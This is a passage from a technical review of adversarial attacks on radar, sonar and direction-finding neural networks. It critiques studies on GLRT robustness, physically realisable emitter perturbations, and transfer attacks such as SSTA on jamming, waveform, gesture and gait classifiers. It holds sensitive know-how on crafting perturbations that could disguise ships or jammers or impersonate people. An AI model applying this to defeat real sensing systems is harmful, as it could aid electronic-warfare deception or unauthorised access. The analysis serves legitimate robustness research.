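For r = 0.1 the bound is 0.21, and for r = 0.316 it is about 0.73. These values of r correspond to a PSR of −20 dB and −10 dB if the perturbation's energy is as concentrated in particular directions as the signal's, but often it is not. For example, with two well-separated sources and noise, all equally strong at each of eight sensors, the strongest direction holds 9/24 of the total power. If a perturbation at −10 dB puts all its energy into a single direction, r is about 0.52 and the bound is 1.3, which allows the covariance matrix to change by more than its own size.

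Even a tight bound on the size of the covariance change would not guarantee an accurate angle estimate. If the attacker could make every reading louder by the factor 1 + r, the covariance matrix would change by exactly 2r + r², the most the bound allows, but every direction would stay the same. A much smaller change of another kind can do more harm, as the DoA network's failure on the same type of input shows. Wang and Sahay accept that a network may amplify small covariance changes, but argue that the GLRT does not, because it depends on the covariance through an inverse and an eigenvector whose sensitivity they can bound.

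That sensitivity can be large, however. The error in the inverse grows with the square of ‖R_old⁻¹‖, and the error in the dominant eigenvector grows as the gap between the two largest eigenvalues shrinks. Wang and Sahay rely on β to keep the inverse from growing too large, but they set β to 0.000001. With noise as strong as the signals, the noise contributes far more to R_old than β does, so β has little effect. For detection, they also estimate an 8-by-8 matrix from only about ten snapshots, which makes its inverse unstable even before an attack.

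The detection test has another gap, because the theorem limits the change in the covariance of the whole recording, whereas the test uses windows of 10 snapshots. An L2 bound would let an attacker concentrate all the perturbation's energy in one window, but an L-infinity bound rules out such a burst. Suppose that a recording of 500 snapshots contains an interferer and equally strong noise. A perturbation with a PSR of −20 dB has 1% of the total energy. Compressed into 10 snapshots, it becomes 50 times stronger, which makes it as strong as the interferer and the wanted signals in the simulation. A burst from a new direction would then look much like the start of a wanted signal, which the GLRT is designed to detect. At −10 dB, the burst would be ten times stronger.

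This example follows from the settings in the letter. Wang and Sahay did not test such a burst, so how often it would cause a false alarm is unknown.

### Attacks aimed at the network and not at the test

Wang and Sahay's experiments do not test their claim that the framework stays robust against an adversary who targets the GLRT directly. They generated the FGSM and PGD perturbations from the network's gradients and then tested the GLRT on them. This amounts to a transfer attack with the network as the surrogate model and the GLRT as the victim. The GLRT's high accuracy shows that these perturbations did not transfer to it. Iterated FGSM also transferred poorly between the two image classifiers that Dong and colleagues used, but that does not show that the second classifier withstands attacks.

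A proper test of the claim would run PGD on the GLRT itself. This is feasible because the inverse and the trace have gradients, as does the dominant eigenvector when the largest eigenvalue is well separated from the second largest. The GLRT may well still do better than the network under this direct attack, since its few operations leave an attacker less to exploit than a network with many thousands of weights. But this is a conjecture, and the theorem is too loose to settle it.

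The DoA results have another problem, because the experiment, as described, used a manipulation that the letter excludes from its scope. The letter applies δ to the antenna readings for detection but to the two covariance matrices for DoA estimation. It later excludes any adversary who manipulates the covariance estimates directly, because such an adversary would break the GLRT. The theorem concerns perturbations of the readings, so it does not apply to the DoA experiment as described.

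A transmitter could not make most of these changes anyway. The DoA network takes in two 8-by-8 complex matrices, or 256 real numbers. A covariance matrix is Hermitian, meaning each entry is the complex conjugate of its mirror image across the diagonal, so only 128 of these numbers are independent. FGSM and PGD adjust all 256 separately, so the result is generally not the covariance matrix of any signal.

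The DoA experiment may not have exposed the GLRT to the attack. In Wang and Sahay's algorithm, the GLRT computes its covariance matrices from the antenna readings. If the experiment followed this algorithm and the attack altered only the network's input, the perturbation never reached the GLRT and could not have lowered its accuracy. The detection experiment is better evidence because it perturbed the readings that both methods used.

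### A classical method that did badly

Zheng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about a different classical method. They simulated one or two sources and an array of eight sensors, normally with 1,024 snapshots. Their network takes in the covariance matrix as three layers of 8 by 8 numbers. The defence they propose, T-ADD, is a second network that cleans this input before it reaches the first. It is a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of its input to other parts. They trained it on pairs of clean and PGD-attacked inputs and tested it against both PGD and MI-FGSM.

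With one source, a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 dB and a PSR of −10 dB, the undefended network had a root-mean-square error of 8.62 degrees under PGD and 9.48 degrees under MI-FGSM. The transformer reduced these errors to 1.41 and 1.61 degrees. On a modulation type absent from its training data, the undefended network under PGD placed only 3.3% of its estimates within 2 degrees of the truth, yet its average confidence was 98%.

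For comparison, Zheng and colleagues ran ESPRIT, a classical method that calculates the angle from the phase shift between two overlapping parts of the array, such as sensors 1 to 7 and sensors 2 to 8. They report that its error remained high under white-box attack and conclude that ESPRIT is not robust. They show ESPRIT's errors only as a curve, and the 8.62 and 9.48 degrees are the network's errors.

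The two studies' results may be compatible, and they most likely differ because the perturbation enters at different points. Zheng and colleagues perturb the covariance matrix that the network takes as input, and their defence cleans that same matrix. ESPRIT depends on exact phase relations between the matrix's entries. If it received the altered matrices, its errors came from changes that an antenna signal could not have produced. The GLRT in the other study may never have been tested on such changes.

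The nominal strengths are also hard to compare. A perturbation of −10 dB on the covariance entries is about 32% of the size of the matrix. A transmitter whose signal is unrelated to the source changes the matrix in proportion to its power, so on a strong, clean signal it would need a PSR of about −5 dB at the antennas to change the matrix that much. The exact strength is also uncertain, because the scaling formula in the T-ADD paper is probably misprinted. As printed, it multiplies the whole attacked input, not just the perturbation, and gives a larger result the weaker the perturbation is meant to be.

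The two papers also score estimates differently. Wang and Sahay count how often the estimate falls on the correct angle of a 2-degree grid, while Zheng and colleagues report root-mean-square error, which a few large misses can dominate. If 99 of 100 estimates are perfect and one is off by 60 degrees, the root-mean-square error is 6 degrees. ESPRIT can therefore have a high root-mean-square error even when most of its estimates are correct.

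An experiment that perturbed the antenna readings and passed them to a network, ESPRIT and the GLRT would show how much of the disagreement remains. The experiment would also have to attack each method using that method's own gradients. In the T-ADD experiments, a network trained on PGD-attacked examples placed 83.5% of its estimates within 2 degrees under PGD but only 1.3% under MI-FGSM, so resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to another, even a similar one.

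A classical check may also be faster than Wang and Sahay assume. They use a network for the first answer because the GLRT is slow. Zheng and colleagues measured 0.40 milliseconds per estimate for their undefended network and 14.06 for the network with the T-ADD defence. Of the classical methods, ESPRIT took 0.62 milliseconds and MUSIC took 20.75. For a small array, a designer could run ESPRIT on every input and raise an alarm whenever it disagreed with the network, though this would work only if the same perturbation did not fool both.

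### What one distant emitter can inject

All these attacks let the perturbation differ freely from sensor to sensor. With 8 sensors and 500 snapshots, the attacker chooses 4,000 complex values. A real transmitter has far less freedom, but neither study restricted its attacks to reflect this. The following argument for the restriction comes from the signal model that both studies use.

Consider one distant emitter at angle θₑ that sends a narrowband signal e(t). It reaches the array as a plane wave, like any other source, and adds

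δ(t) = a(θₑ) e(t).

All eight sensors receive the same signal, apart from the fixed phase steps in the steering vector. The perturbation is therefore an 8 × 500 matrix of rank one, so every row is a multiple of every other row. The attacker chooses 500 complex values, one per snapshot, instead of 4,000. The angle θₑ depends on the emitter's position.

This restriction weakens a gradient attack. If the gradient has equal energy in all eight spatial directions, the emitter can use only an eighth of that energy, so for the same power the loss rises about 35% as fast. To compensate, the emitter would need eight times the power, or 9 dB more. An emitter in the direction where the network is most sensitive would need less extra power.

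Against a network that takes in the covariance matrix, most of the 500 values do not matter either. Suppose that e(t) is uncorrelated with the signals already present. The cross terms XΔᴴ and ΔXᴴ then average out to nearly zero, and what is left is

R′ ≈ R + P a(θₑ)a(θₑ)ᴴ,

where P is the emitter's power. This is exactly what an ordinary second source at θₑ would add. The attacker controls its power and perhaps its angle, and no choice of waveform will make the covariance matrix look like anything but a scene with an extra source. The relative change is about r² instead of 2r + r², so for r = 0.1 it is 0.01 and not 0.21.

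A network may still handle such a scene badly, for example if its designers trained it only on single sources. But then any second transmitter could cause the same error by accident. The GLRT for DoA estimation should work well here, because it reports the strongest new source. In Wang and Sahay's set-up, an uncorrelated emitter would have to match the energy of the wanted signal to displace it, a PSR of about −7 dB by their definition.

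An emitter can do more if it copies the source's signal in step. Its contribution is then c·a(θₑ)s(t), where the complex number c holds the relative amplitude and phase, and the readings become

x(t) = [a(θ) + c·a(θₑ)] s(t) + n(t).

The array still receives what looks like one source, but with a distorted steering vector. The gradient formula leads to the same kind of signal. For an emitter at θₑ, the most effective small e(t) is proportional to a(θₑ)ᴴG x(t). With one source, this is a scaled copy of s(t), apart from the noise, which the attacker cannot know. Once the emitter's position and power are fixed, the attacker can use the network's weights only to choose the phase.

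Not having the model's weights is therefore less of a handicap in this type of attack than in an ordinary digital one. An attacker without them could in principle try twelve phases 30 degrees apart, one of which would lie within 15 degrees of the best phase and achieve at least 97% of its first-order effect. The difficulty is then physical, because the emitter has to track the source's signal and hold a steady phase relation at the array while either of them may be moving. The attacker also needs some sign of which phase worked.

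A simple calculation shows how far a second emitter can shift a classical method's estimate. Eight sensors are half a wavelength apart, the source is straight ahead, and the method chooses the steering vector closest to the dominant eigenvector of R. An emitter with a tenth of the source's power shifts the estimate by less than half a degree if its signal is uncorrelated with the source's. If it copies the source's signal with the right phase from about 12 degrees to the side, roughly the worst position, the shift is about 2 degrees. Zheng and colleagues report far larger errors of 8 to 9 degrees for the attacked network, but those attacks could alter covariance entries.

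The restriction applies most strictly to a network that uses R. A network that takes raw I/Q samples, such as Wang and Sahay's detection network, receives all 500 values, so the attacker can choose a waveform as well as a power and a phase. The GLRT for detection also responds to changes over time, as in the burst example.

Three conditions relax the restriction. The first is multipath, in which reflections from the ground or buildings reach the array from several angles. If the reflections arrive nearly together, the perturbation still has rank one, but a mixture of steering vectors replaces a(θₑ). If they arrive more than a sample apart, the rank can rise to the number of separate paths. The attacker still sends only one sequence of values, and the surroundings determine how it reaches each sensor.

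Close to the array, the wavefront is curved, so the phase steps also depend on distance. The perturbation still has rank one, but its vector no longer matches any distant direction. By the usual rule, the near field extends to 2D²/λ, where D is the length of the array. For eight antennas at 10 GHz, this is about 70 centimetres, too close to matter on a road. For a 100-metre underwater array receiving at 3 kHz, it is 40 kilometres.

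Using several emitters relaxes the restriction most. Each one adds 500 values and raises the perturbation's rank by at most one, so eight emitters at different angles could in principle produce any perturbation of the eight sensors. They would need a common clock, accurate phases and a known path to the array. If they were close together, their steering vectors would be almost the same, and they would need enormous power to create the differences between sensors that a digital attack can create directly.

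### Sonar

The same model describes an underwater array, but its assumptions fail more often there. In shallow water the surface and the seabed both reflect sound, and a long array has a large near field. An attacker's emitter can therefore produce more varied patterns across the sensors, but the patterns are harder to predict and control. The published sonar attacks do not involve these effects because they work on finished images and spectrograms.

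Side-scan sonar images the seabed on both sides of a vehicle. *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* (2023) presents LASA, an attack on classifiers of these images. LASA first splits an image into three parameters using the Lambertian model, a simple description of how a rough surface scatters sound. Common versions of the model use the strength of the sound that reaches the seabed, the seabed's reflectivity and the angle at which the sound meets it. LASA then backpropagates the gradient to the three parameters, changes them and computes a new image from them, whereas ordinary attacks change pixels directly.

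The victim model was a ResNet-101 network that sorted images into three categories. One step of LASA reduced its accuracy to 7.31%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common categories. The iterative version reduced it to 0.00%. Targeted LASA attacks, meant to produce a particular wrong category, succeeded in 97.03% of cases. The abstract does not report transfer to a second network.

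Using a scattering model to alter the image makes the result look more like something a sonar could record, but it does not show that anyone could build the seabed it depicts. An attacker would have to change the slope or reflectivity of the bottom across the whole imaged area. Changing only a small part of the scene, for instance by placing a panel beside the object, would be more realistic but would give the attacker much less freedom.

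Passive sonar offers an attacker a different opportunity, because a ship's crew can change the noise their ship makes. *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2023) describes attacks on networks that recognise a ship's type from its noise. The experiments used ShipsEar and DeepShip, two collections of real recordings, cut into 5-second pieces. The networks take in a Mel-spectrogram, which shows how the sound's energy is distributed over time and frequency, with finer detail at low frequencies. Two of the four networks were convolutional (ResNet18 and DenseNet169) and two were transformers.

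Without an attack, the networks recognised more than 90% of the pieces from ShipsEar and about 78% of those from DeepShip. At the largest step size tested, FGSM and PGD lowered the accuracy of all four networks below 25% on ShipsEar and below 20% on DeepShip. PGD brought three of the networks close to 0% on DeepShip. The perturbations had a PSR of roughly −14 to −25 dB, measured on the spectrogram.

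The networks resisted small perturbations better when their inputs were MFCCs, a compressed description of the spectrum that is common in speech recognition, although the largest perturbations still reduced their accuracy to below 30%. The transformers seemed more fragile than the convolutional networks under small perturbations. But the experimenters scaled the transformers' inputs to half the spread of the others, so a perturbation of the same size may have been relatively larger for them. The accuracy without attack may also be too high, because the experimenters apparently divided pieces of recordings, rather than whole recordings, at random between the training and test data. Both sets could therefore contain pieces from the same voyage of the same ship.

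These attacks are even further from being reproducible as sound in the water. FGSM raises some spectrogram cells and lowers others. A loudspeaker on the hull can easily add energy, but to remove it, the loudspeaker would have to cancel the ship's own noise with the correct phase at a distant hydrophone. Neighbouring spectrogram columns also share samples, so an arbitrary pattern of changes may not correspond to any sound. The perturbation would also have to survive reflections and background noise on its way to the hydrophone.

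The ship-noise experiments used each network's own gradients and did not test transfer, but their results offer a hint about it. On ResNet18, FGSM and PGD both tended to push a given type of ship into the same wrong class, but different networks made different mistakes. An attacker who wants a tanker to pass for a specific other type of ship may therefore need to know which network the sonar uses. Causing any misclassification could be easier, and under attack all four networks classified many tankers in DeepShip as cargo ships.

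Building a good surrogate model may also be harder for sonar than for radar. Aubard and colleagues note that researchers keep most sonar data private and that images from different brands of sonar differ enough to mislead a network. If an attacker trains a surrogate on one brand and the target uses another, the perturbation has to transfer between brands as well as between networks. The same differences would make it harder for a defender to train on realistic attacks, as *ROSAR* (2024) does for object detection in side-scan images.

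Research on the subject is also new. Aubard and colleagues compare their survey of sonar networks with eight earlier ones, none of which covers adversarial attacks. By contrast, researchers have crafted perturbations on one network that classifies radar signals and measured their effect on others.

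## Transfer between networks that classify radar signals

Four studies have measured how often a perturbation crafted on one radar network fools another. The networks recognise jamming, waveforms, hand gestures or gait, and the rates range from 0% to 100%. The rate depends partly on the attack method, but often more on the choice of surrogate, the network used to craft the perturbation.

### Why a perturbation carries over

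Suppose an attacker moves an input x a small distance ε along the surrogate's gradient gₛ, so that δ = ε gₛ/‖gₛ‖₂. If gᵥ is the victim's gradient at the same input, the victim's loss rises by about

δᵀgᵥ = ε ‖gᵥ‖₂ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would gain ε‖gᵥ‖₂, so cos φ is the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. For an input of 4,000 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016. With a cosine of 0.2, the transferred perturbation works about 13 times as well as random noise of the same energy, but only a fifth as well as a white-box perturbation. To close that gap the attacker would need 14 dB more power.

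The gradients agree to the extent that both networks rely on the same features of the signal. Ozbulak and colleagues found signs of such features in their radar gesture data. They replaced one range-Doppler map at a time with a neutral one and measured how much the network's score for the correct gesture changed. They then examined perturbations that had transferred between two copies of a small network, each trained on different people. The perturbations were concentrated in the maps that most affected the score, which came from the gesture itself rather than the padding after it. Other networks trained on the same gestures probably depend on those maps too.

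A surrogate also has peculiarities of its own, from its architecture and the randomness of training. Its gradient reflects these too, and an attack exploits them more as it takes more steps. This overfitting explains why iterated FGSM transferred worse than one-step FGSM in Dong and colleagues' test on photographs.

Xing and colleagues tracked the cosine over 20 steps on radar signals, with a ResNet18 as the surrogate and three other networks as victims. The cosine rose for roughly the first eight steps, then fell and levelled off around the eleventh. Each step is a tenth of the maximum change allowed to an input number, so many of the numbers would have reached that limit by then.

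A higher cosine did not lead to better transfer, though. VMI-FGSM, a version of MI-FGSM that also uses gradients from random points around the current input, had a higher cosine than the attack Xing and colleagues propose in nearly all the later steps. Yet it fooled a DenseNet in 78% of cases, compared with 96% for their attack, and a Conformer, a type of Transformer, in 42%, compared with 59%. They suggest that their attack ends in a broad region of high loss, while VMI-FGSM ends in a narrow one that a different network may not share, but they did not measure the width of these regions. A simpler possible explanation is that the cosine describes only the next small step, while success depends on where all 20 steps lead.

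### How attackers reduce overfitting

The momentum term in MI-FGSM is one remedy, and random input transformations go further. The attacker looks for a perturbation that maximises

E_T[L(f(T(x + δ)), y)],

where f is the surrogate, T is a random change to the input and E_T is the average over many such changes. In practice the attacker applies a few random changes at each step and averages the resulting gradients. For photographs, common changes are to resize, shift or blend in another picture. A pattern that raises the loss only when every pixel is in its exact place does not survive the averaging.

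An ensemble attack maximises the summed loss of several surrogates. A perturbation that misleads all of them is more likely to mislead another network, because it can't depend on the peculiarities of just one. None of the four radar studies combined surrogates, so their results may understate what a well-prepared attacker could do.

### Nine networks that recognise jamming

Xing and colleagues ran the largest of the four tests. They simulated their signals because real recordings of military jamming are secret. The dataset has ten types of jamming, six simple and four composite, with 1,000 signals of each type. Each signal has 2,000 I/Q samples, or 4,000 numbers, scaled to between −1 and 1.

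Four of the nine networks are convolutional networks, which build their answer from short stretches of the signal. Three are recurrent networks, which read the signal in order and keep a running memory. The other two are Transformers. Each network served as the surrogate for the other eight, which gives 72 transfer pairs. Every network was more than 98% accurate on the 1,000 attack signals before they were altered, so ordinary mistakes add little to the success rates.

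The attack could change each number in a recording by at most 0.05. If the numbers have a root-mean-square (RMS) value of 0.5, the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is at most 20 log₁₀(0.05/0.5) = −20 dB. The limit is higher for some of the jamming types because they are intermittent. If a jammer transmits a fifth of the time, with an RMS value of 0.5 while it is on, the RMS value over the whole recording is 0.22 and the limit rises to −13 dB. Some of the perturbation then falls in gaps where the jammer would otherwise be silent.

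At each step, Xing and colleagues' Segmented Spatio-Temporal Attack (SSTA) makes ten altered versions of the signal. For each version, it cuts the signal at random points into three pieces, shifts each piece slightly in time, randomly either adds noise to the piece or rotates its phase, and rejoins the pieces. It then averages the surrogate's gradients over the ten versions and takes a momentum step. The cuts are meant to stop the perturbation from relying on patterns that run through the whole recording, which different networks process differently.

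Averaged over the 72 pairs, SSTA fooled the victim in 67.01% of cases. The best of the eight older methods, VMI-FGSM, reached 56.65%. One-step FGSM reached 40.49% and MI-FGSM 43.61%, so iteration with momentum added only three percentage points. Some methods designed for photographs did worse than FGSM, including blending in other signals (37.87%) and smoothing the gradient (30.33%). Xing and colleagues argue that such methods destroy the phase relations that matter in radar signals.

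The averages for each family show where SSTA had difficulty. Xing and colleagues report the rates between families, and the rates within each family can be calculated from their other averages.

| Surrogate | Convolutional victim | Recurrent victim | Transformer victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | about 86% | 76.85% | 52.73% |
| Recurrent | 60.07% | about 72% | 42.55% |
| Transformer | 66.50% | 71.17% | about 40% |

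The two Transformers seem to have been harder to fool whatever the surrogate. SSTA's success rate against them averaged about 47%, and it was no better when the surrogate was itself a Transformer, although the figure for Transformer surrogates comes from just two surrogate-target pairs. MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM show the same pattern. Xing and colleagues instead attribute the low rates against Transformers to the gap between architectures.

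The choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice between the two best attacks. SSTA averaged 80.01% with its best surrogate, a convolutional network called SEResNet, and 50.25% with its worst, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers. With two of the recurrent surrogates, VMI-FGSM did slightly better than SSTA, the newer method.

The attack's effect also varied with the type of jamming. For sweep jamming and two other types, the perturbation barely moved the signals in the victim networks' internal representations, and Xing and colleagues conclude that such small changes can hardly move them across a decision boundary. An average over ten types can therefore hide types that an attacker could not disguise.

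The study reports no control with random noise of the same strength. Attacks under the same limit had different success rates, which shows that the direction of the perturbation matters, but part of each rate may be due to an effect that random noise would also have.

### Where SSTA's advantage comes from

Xing and colleagues also removed parts of SSTA one at a time, apparently on a smaller set of 100 signals. MI-FGSM transferred in 43.89% of these cases and the full method in 67.46%. Time shifts alone gave 52.07%, while random noise or phase rotation without time shifts gave 65.19%, so the shifts add little once the other distortions are present. SSTA reduced success on the surrogate itself from 93.11% to 85.00%.

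Most of the gain over MI-FGSM came from cutting the signal into pieces. When Xing and colleagues applied the same distortions to the whole signal, transfer reached only 47.26%, barely more than MI-FGSM. Two pieces gave 64.31%, three gave 67.46% and ten gave 69.71%.

This weakens the claim that SSTA owes its transfer to the physics of the radio channel. A real delay or phase error affects a short recording almost uniformly, as in the version without cuts. A channel would not normally rotate one third of a recording by 40 degrees and the next third by 200. Most of the gain in transfer therefore comes from the variety of the distortions, whether or not they are realistic.

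Averaging over more random versions also helped, but with diminishing returns. One version per step gave 59.86%, ten gave 67.46% and twenty gave 69.39%. With ten versions, SSTA took 0.8 seconds to compute each perturbation. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that fast-moving electronic warfare would require a response within microseconds. An attacker could prepare perturbations for planned false echoes in advance, but only if the radar's pulse is predictable.

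### The perturbation in a simulated receiver

To test whether the perturbation still works after reception, Xing and colleagues shifted each of 256 signals by up to 30 samples, rotated its phase by any angle, and added noise. They counted only signals that the network still recognised under the same distortion without the perturbation, so the success rate excludes errors caused by the distortion alone.

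SSTA's rate stayed at 100% for every shift and phase, while the older methods fell to about 72% in some cases. The phase test is less demanding than it may appear because the jammer transmits the perturbation together with its false echoes. The channel rotates both by the same angle, so their relative phase does not change. An attacker who wants to alter the echo of someone else's aircraft doesn't have this advantage. The simulated shift is also cyclic, so samples pushed off the end of the recording reappear at the beginning.

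This test seems to have used ResNet18 both to craft the perturbations and to classify the distorted signals. If so, it measures whether a white-box perturbation survives distortion. The 67.01% comes from undistorted signals and the 100% from a known network, so neither figure gives the success rate for a distorted signal against an unknown network.

The noise results are also hard to interpret. Xing and colleagues report that SSTA's rate closely follows the network's accuracy on unattacked signals as noise increases, and they treat this accuracy as the upper limit. But their counting rule already excludes signals that noise alone makes unrecognisable, so the limit should be 100% at any noise level. The curve may therefore show something other than the rate defined by that rule.

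They also passed one example of false-target jamming through a matched filter. The highest peak lost 0.000 dB, and the background rose by 5.812 dB. An exact zero is surprising, because even a weak perturbation usually changes a peak slightly. It would be expected if the researchers had scaled each output to its own maximum before comparing them.

The background power between the peaks rises by a factor of 3.8. Xing and colleagues say a CFAR test can tolerate this, but they report no results from running one. Since the test sets its threshold from the surrounding cells, a higher background also raises the threshold. The strongest false echoes would still exceed it, while weaker ones might go undetected. The jammer could then fool the recognition network but lose some of its false targets.

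### Three waveforms and a recurring rate

The number of classes strongly affects what a success rate means. *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* describes attacks that a radar could use to disguise its own waveform from a hostile receiver. The simulated signals had only three types of waveform, with noise from a tenth to ten times the signal's power. The networks classified colour images of each signal's spectrogram. The experimenters crafted perturbations on five larger networks and tested them on four small ones designed for mobile devices or similar uses.

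One study compared FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, with a method that combines momentum, random transformations and gradient smoothing. The combined method transferred in about 63% of cases on average, against about 35% for PGD. The techniques from image attacks that failed on I/Q samples worked better here, perhaps because these inputs are images.

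However, 11 of the 80 transfer rates for these four attacks are exactly 66.67%, and many others are close to it. If the three waveforms are equally common, a network that gives the same answer for every attacked signal is wrong in exactly two thirds of cases, which is probably what happened in many of these tests. If so, the attack would always disguise two of the waveforms and never the third, and the attacker would need to know which answer the network gives.

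Some victim networks may also have been sensitive to perturbations of any kind. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, an EfficientNet misclassified 40 to 67% of the signals with every surrogate, while a DenseNet misclassified at most 7% of the same signals. Random noise of equal strength might have caused as many errors in the EfficientNet, but the paper reports no such test.

An image attack also doesn't produce a signal that the radar can transmit, because the image records the strength of each frequency but not its phase. Another method in the paper alters the complex values from which the software makes the image, then converts them back into a signal. This method transferred in about 59% of cases.

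A second experiment used networks with similar designs, four from the ResNet series and four from the VGG series. The paper reports transfer rates above 50% in most cases, but the attack on images passed that level in 19 of 24 pairs and the attack that produces a signal in only 12 of 24. Transfer also depended on which network in a series was the surrogate. With the image attack, perturbations from the smallest VGG network fooled the largest in 64% of cases, while those from the largest fooled the smallest in only 16%.

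### Surrogates trained on different people

In most transfer tests, the surrogate and the victim are trained on the same examples. Ozbulak and colleagues separated the effect of the training data from that of the architecture. They used 2,347 radar recordings of nine people making six hand gestures, divided the people into two groups, and trained a copy of each network on each group's recordings.

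The experiments used three architectures: a small convolutional network with about 650,000 weights, a version of ResNeXt with 8.1 million, and a network of 17.8 million weights that adds a recurrent layer. Iterated FGSM succeeded in 100% of white-box cases. The table gives its success rates for transfer between different architectures in the second and third black-box scenarios, where the attacker does not know the victim's architecture.

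| Surrogate and victim | Trained on the same people | Trained on different people |
|---|---|---|
| Small network to ResNeXt | 35% | 30% |
| ResNeXt to small network | 28% | 19% |
| Small network to recurrent network | 35% | 26% |
| ResNeXt to recurrent network | 38% | 24% |

The success rate fell by 5 to 14 percentage points when the attacker did not have the victim's training data. Both groups came from the same collection, so the drop would probably be larger for an attacker who had to record different people with a different radar in a different room.

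Knowing the architecture helped less reliably. When the surrogate and victim had the same design but were trained on data from different people, the rate was 79% for the small network, 35% for ResNeXt and 13% for the recurrent network. An attacker facing the recurrent network would therefore have done better with a surrogate of a different architecture, even without the victim's data.

These comparisons between surrogates are flawed because the perturbations differed in strength. In the tests with matching designs, the small network's perturbations that transferred had a median L2 norm of 2.27, compared with 0.24 for ResNeXt's. The small network's perturbations may have transferred better because they were nearly ten times as large. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the low rates partly to a time limit on each attack, which most affected slower surrogates such as ResNeXt. Even without an attack,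 the networks recognised only 66 to 74% of gestures by new people, so many inputs may have lain close to a decision boundary.

The padding attack alters only the neutral maps that the software adds after short gestures. The attacker prepares it in advance and can reuse it on other recordings, so it avoids the time limit. Changes concentrated in a few maps did not reliably work, so Ozbulak and colleagues spread the changes evenly by adjusting the three least altered maps at each step.

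The padding attack succeeded in 41% of cases when transferred from the small network to a ResNeXt trained on different people, compared with 30% for iterated FGSM. It did better than iterated FGSM in four of the six black-box comparisons, although with larger perturbations, and no better in the other two. It has little effect on long gestures such as drumming, which leave almost no padding. Its success also depends on the surrogate and the victim using the same neutral map in preprocessing, which the experimenters computed from the whole collection, including the recordings that the attacker was not supposed to have.

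### Aiming for a particular wrong answer

The rates for gestures are lower than those for jamming partly because Ozbulak and colleagues tested targeted attacks, which succeed only if the network gives a wrong answer chosen beforehand, while Xing and colleagues counted any wrong answer.

Let zⱼ be the victim network's score for class j. An untargeted attack on an input of class y succeeds if zⱼ > z_y for at least one other class j. A targeted attack towards class t succeeds only if z_t > zⱼ for every other class j. With ten classes, a targeted attack must satisfy nine inequalities, while an untargeted attack needs only one of nine to hold. The same perturbation may move an input out of its correct class on two networks but into a different wrong class on each. If SSTA's 67.01% success rate were spread evenly over the nine wrong types of jamming, each type would result in only about 7% of cases.

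*Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures* (Yang and Yang, 2026) tests targeted transfer between networks that identify people from the way their moving limbs shift the radar's frequency. An intruder might want to pass for a particular person who has access. Yang and Yang recorded six people walking towards and away from a radar indoors, and turned the echoes into 4,755 spectrograms. They trained four general image classifiers and three networks designed for radar gait recognition, all of which were at least 95% accurate.

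Since the spectrograms of different people look alike, a perturbation aimed at one person can easily move the prediction towards another. To prevent this, Yang and Yang keep the usual loss for the target label and add a second term based on the surrogate's average scores for the target person, which also reflect how much that person resembles everyone else. At each step they subtract the direction that leads towards another person chosen at random. They also compute gradients on crops around the parts of the spectrogram where the surrogate is most sensitive, since limb movements carry most of the information about identity.

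The attack's reported average success rate is 35.5%, compared with 28.5% for the best older method. Both averages include white-box cases, in which the surrogate and the victim are the same network. Without these cases, the averages fall to 24.5% and 17.6%. The attack still leads by about 7 percentage points, but it fails in about three quarters of transfers.

Transfer success depended heavily on the type of network. Attacks succeeded 46% of the time on average between two general image classifiers and 30% between two radar networks. The average was only 15% from an image classifier to a radar network, and 10% in the opposite direction. Attacks built on two of the three radar networks succeeded against image classifiers only 2 to 4% of the time. An outsider who downloads a standard image classifier to attack a purpose-built gait recogniser should therefore expect a success rate closer to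 15% than to the published average, even with access to the victim's training data.

Weaker perturbations were also less effective. Yang and Yang allowed each pixel to change by up to 16 out of 255 levels. Halving that limit lowered the average for perturbations from a ResNet50, including the white-box case, from 46.6% to 28.0%. Moderate noise on the finished spectrogram had little effect, but an attacker on foot could change only the echoes, and Yang and Yang did not test such an attack.

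They repeated the comparison on a second, smaller set of spectrograms in which the same number of people also ran, jumped, crawled and punched. They report averages of 32.1% for their method and 28.1% for the best alternative, again including the white-box cases. However, the detailed results for their method on this set are identical to those they give for a reduced version of the attack on the walking data. The averages may be correct, but they cannot be checked against the published details.

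### What the surrogate and the victim share

In *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers*, Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik (2025) introduce a network that classifies objects on the road from point clouds, which are sets of radar detections collected over several frames. They attack this network using recorded radar data. According to the abstract, barely noticeable changes severely reduced the network's accuracy. The abstract mentions no test on another network, so the result shows a weakness in this design but gives no transfer rate.

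The other studies gave the surrogate a good deal in common with the victim.

| Study and task | Training data | Input format and labels | Aim of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues: jamming | One simulated collection; no separate sets mentioned | Shared | Any wrong answer |
| *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*: waveforms | One simulated collection; no separate sets mentioned | Shared | Any wrong answer |
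| Ozbulak and colleagues: gestures | Same people, or different people from one collection | Shared | A chosen wrong answer |
| Yang and Yang: gait | Shared | Shared | A chosen wrong answer |

Sharing the input format can help an attacker as much as sharing the data. If one network takes I/Q samples and the other takes spectrograms, the attacker has to produce a real signal, and its effect may not survive a conversion the surrogate never used. None of the four studies varied the format in this way, and none varied the labels, although a real jamming recogniser might group the ten types into four or include types that the attacker has never seen.

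The choice of surrogate can inflate a reported success rate even when the attacker has no access to the victim's data. In Yang and Yang's gait results, the success rate averages 24.5% over all transfer pairs, 48% with the best surrogate for each victim, and 5% with the worst. An outsider can't identify the best surrogate without testing perturbations on the victim, which would be a query attack. Highlighting the best pair therefore credits the attacker with information that the threat model rules out.

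The same problem can arise when researchers tune an attack. Xing and colleagues chose the number of pieces and random versions after measuring their effect on the victim networks. They settled on moderate values rather than those with the highest transfer, so their results are probably inflated only slightly. Yang and Yang likewise chose several settings by comparing success rates on the networks used for the final results. A stricter test would choose these settings on some networks and report the results on others.

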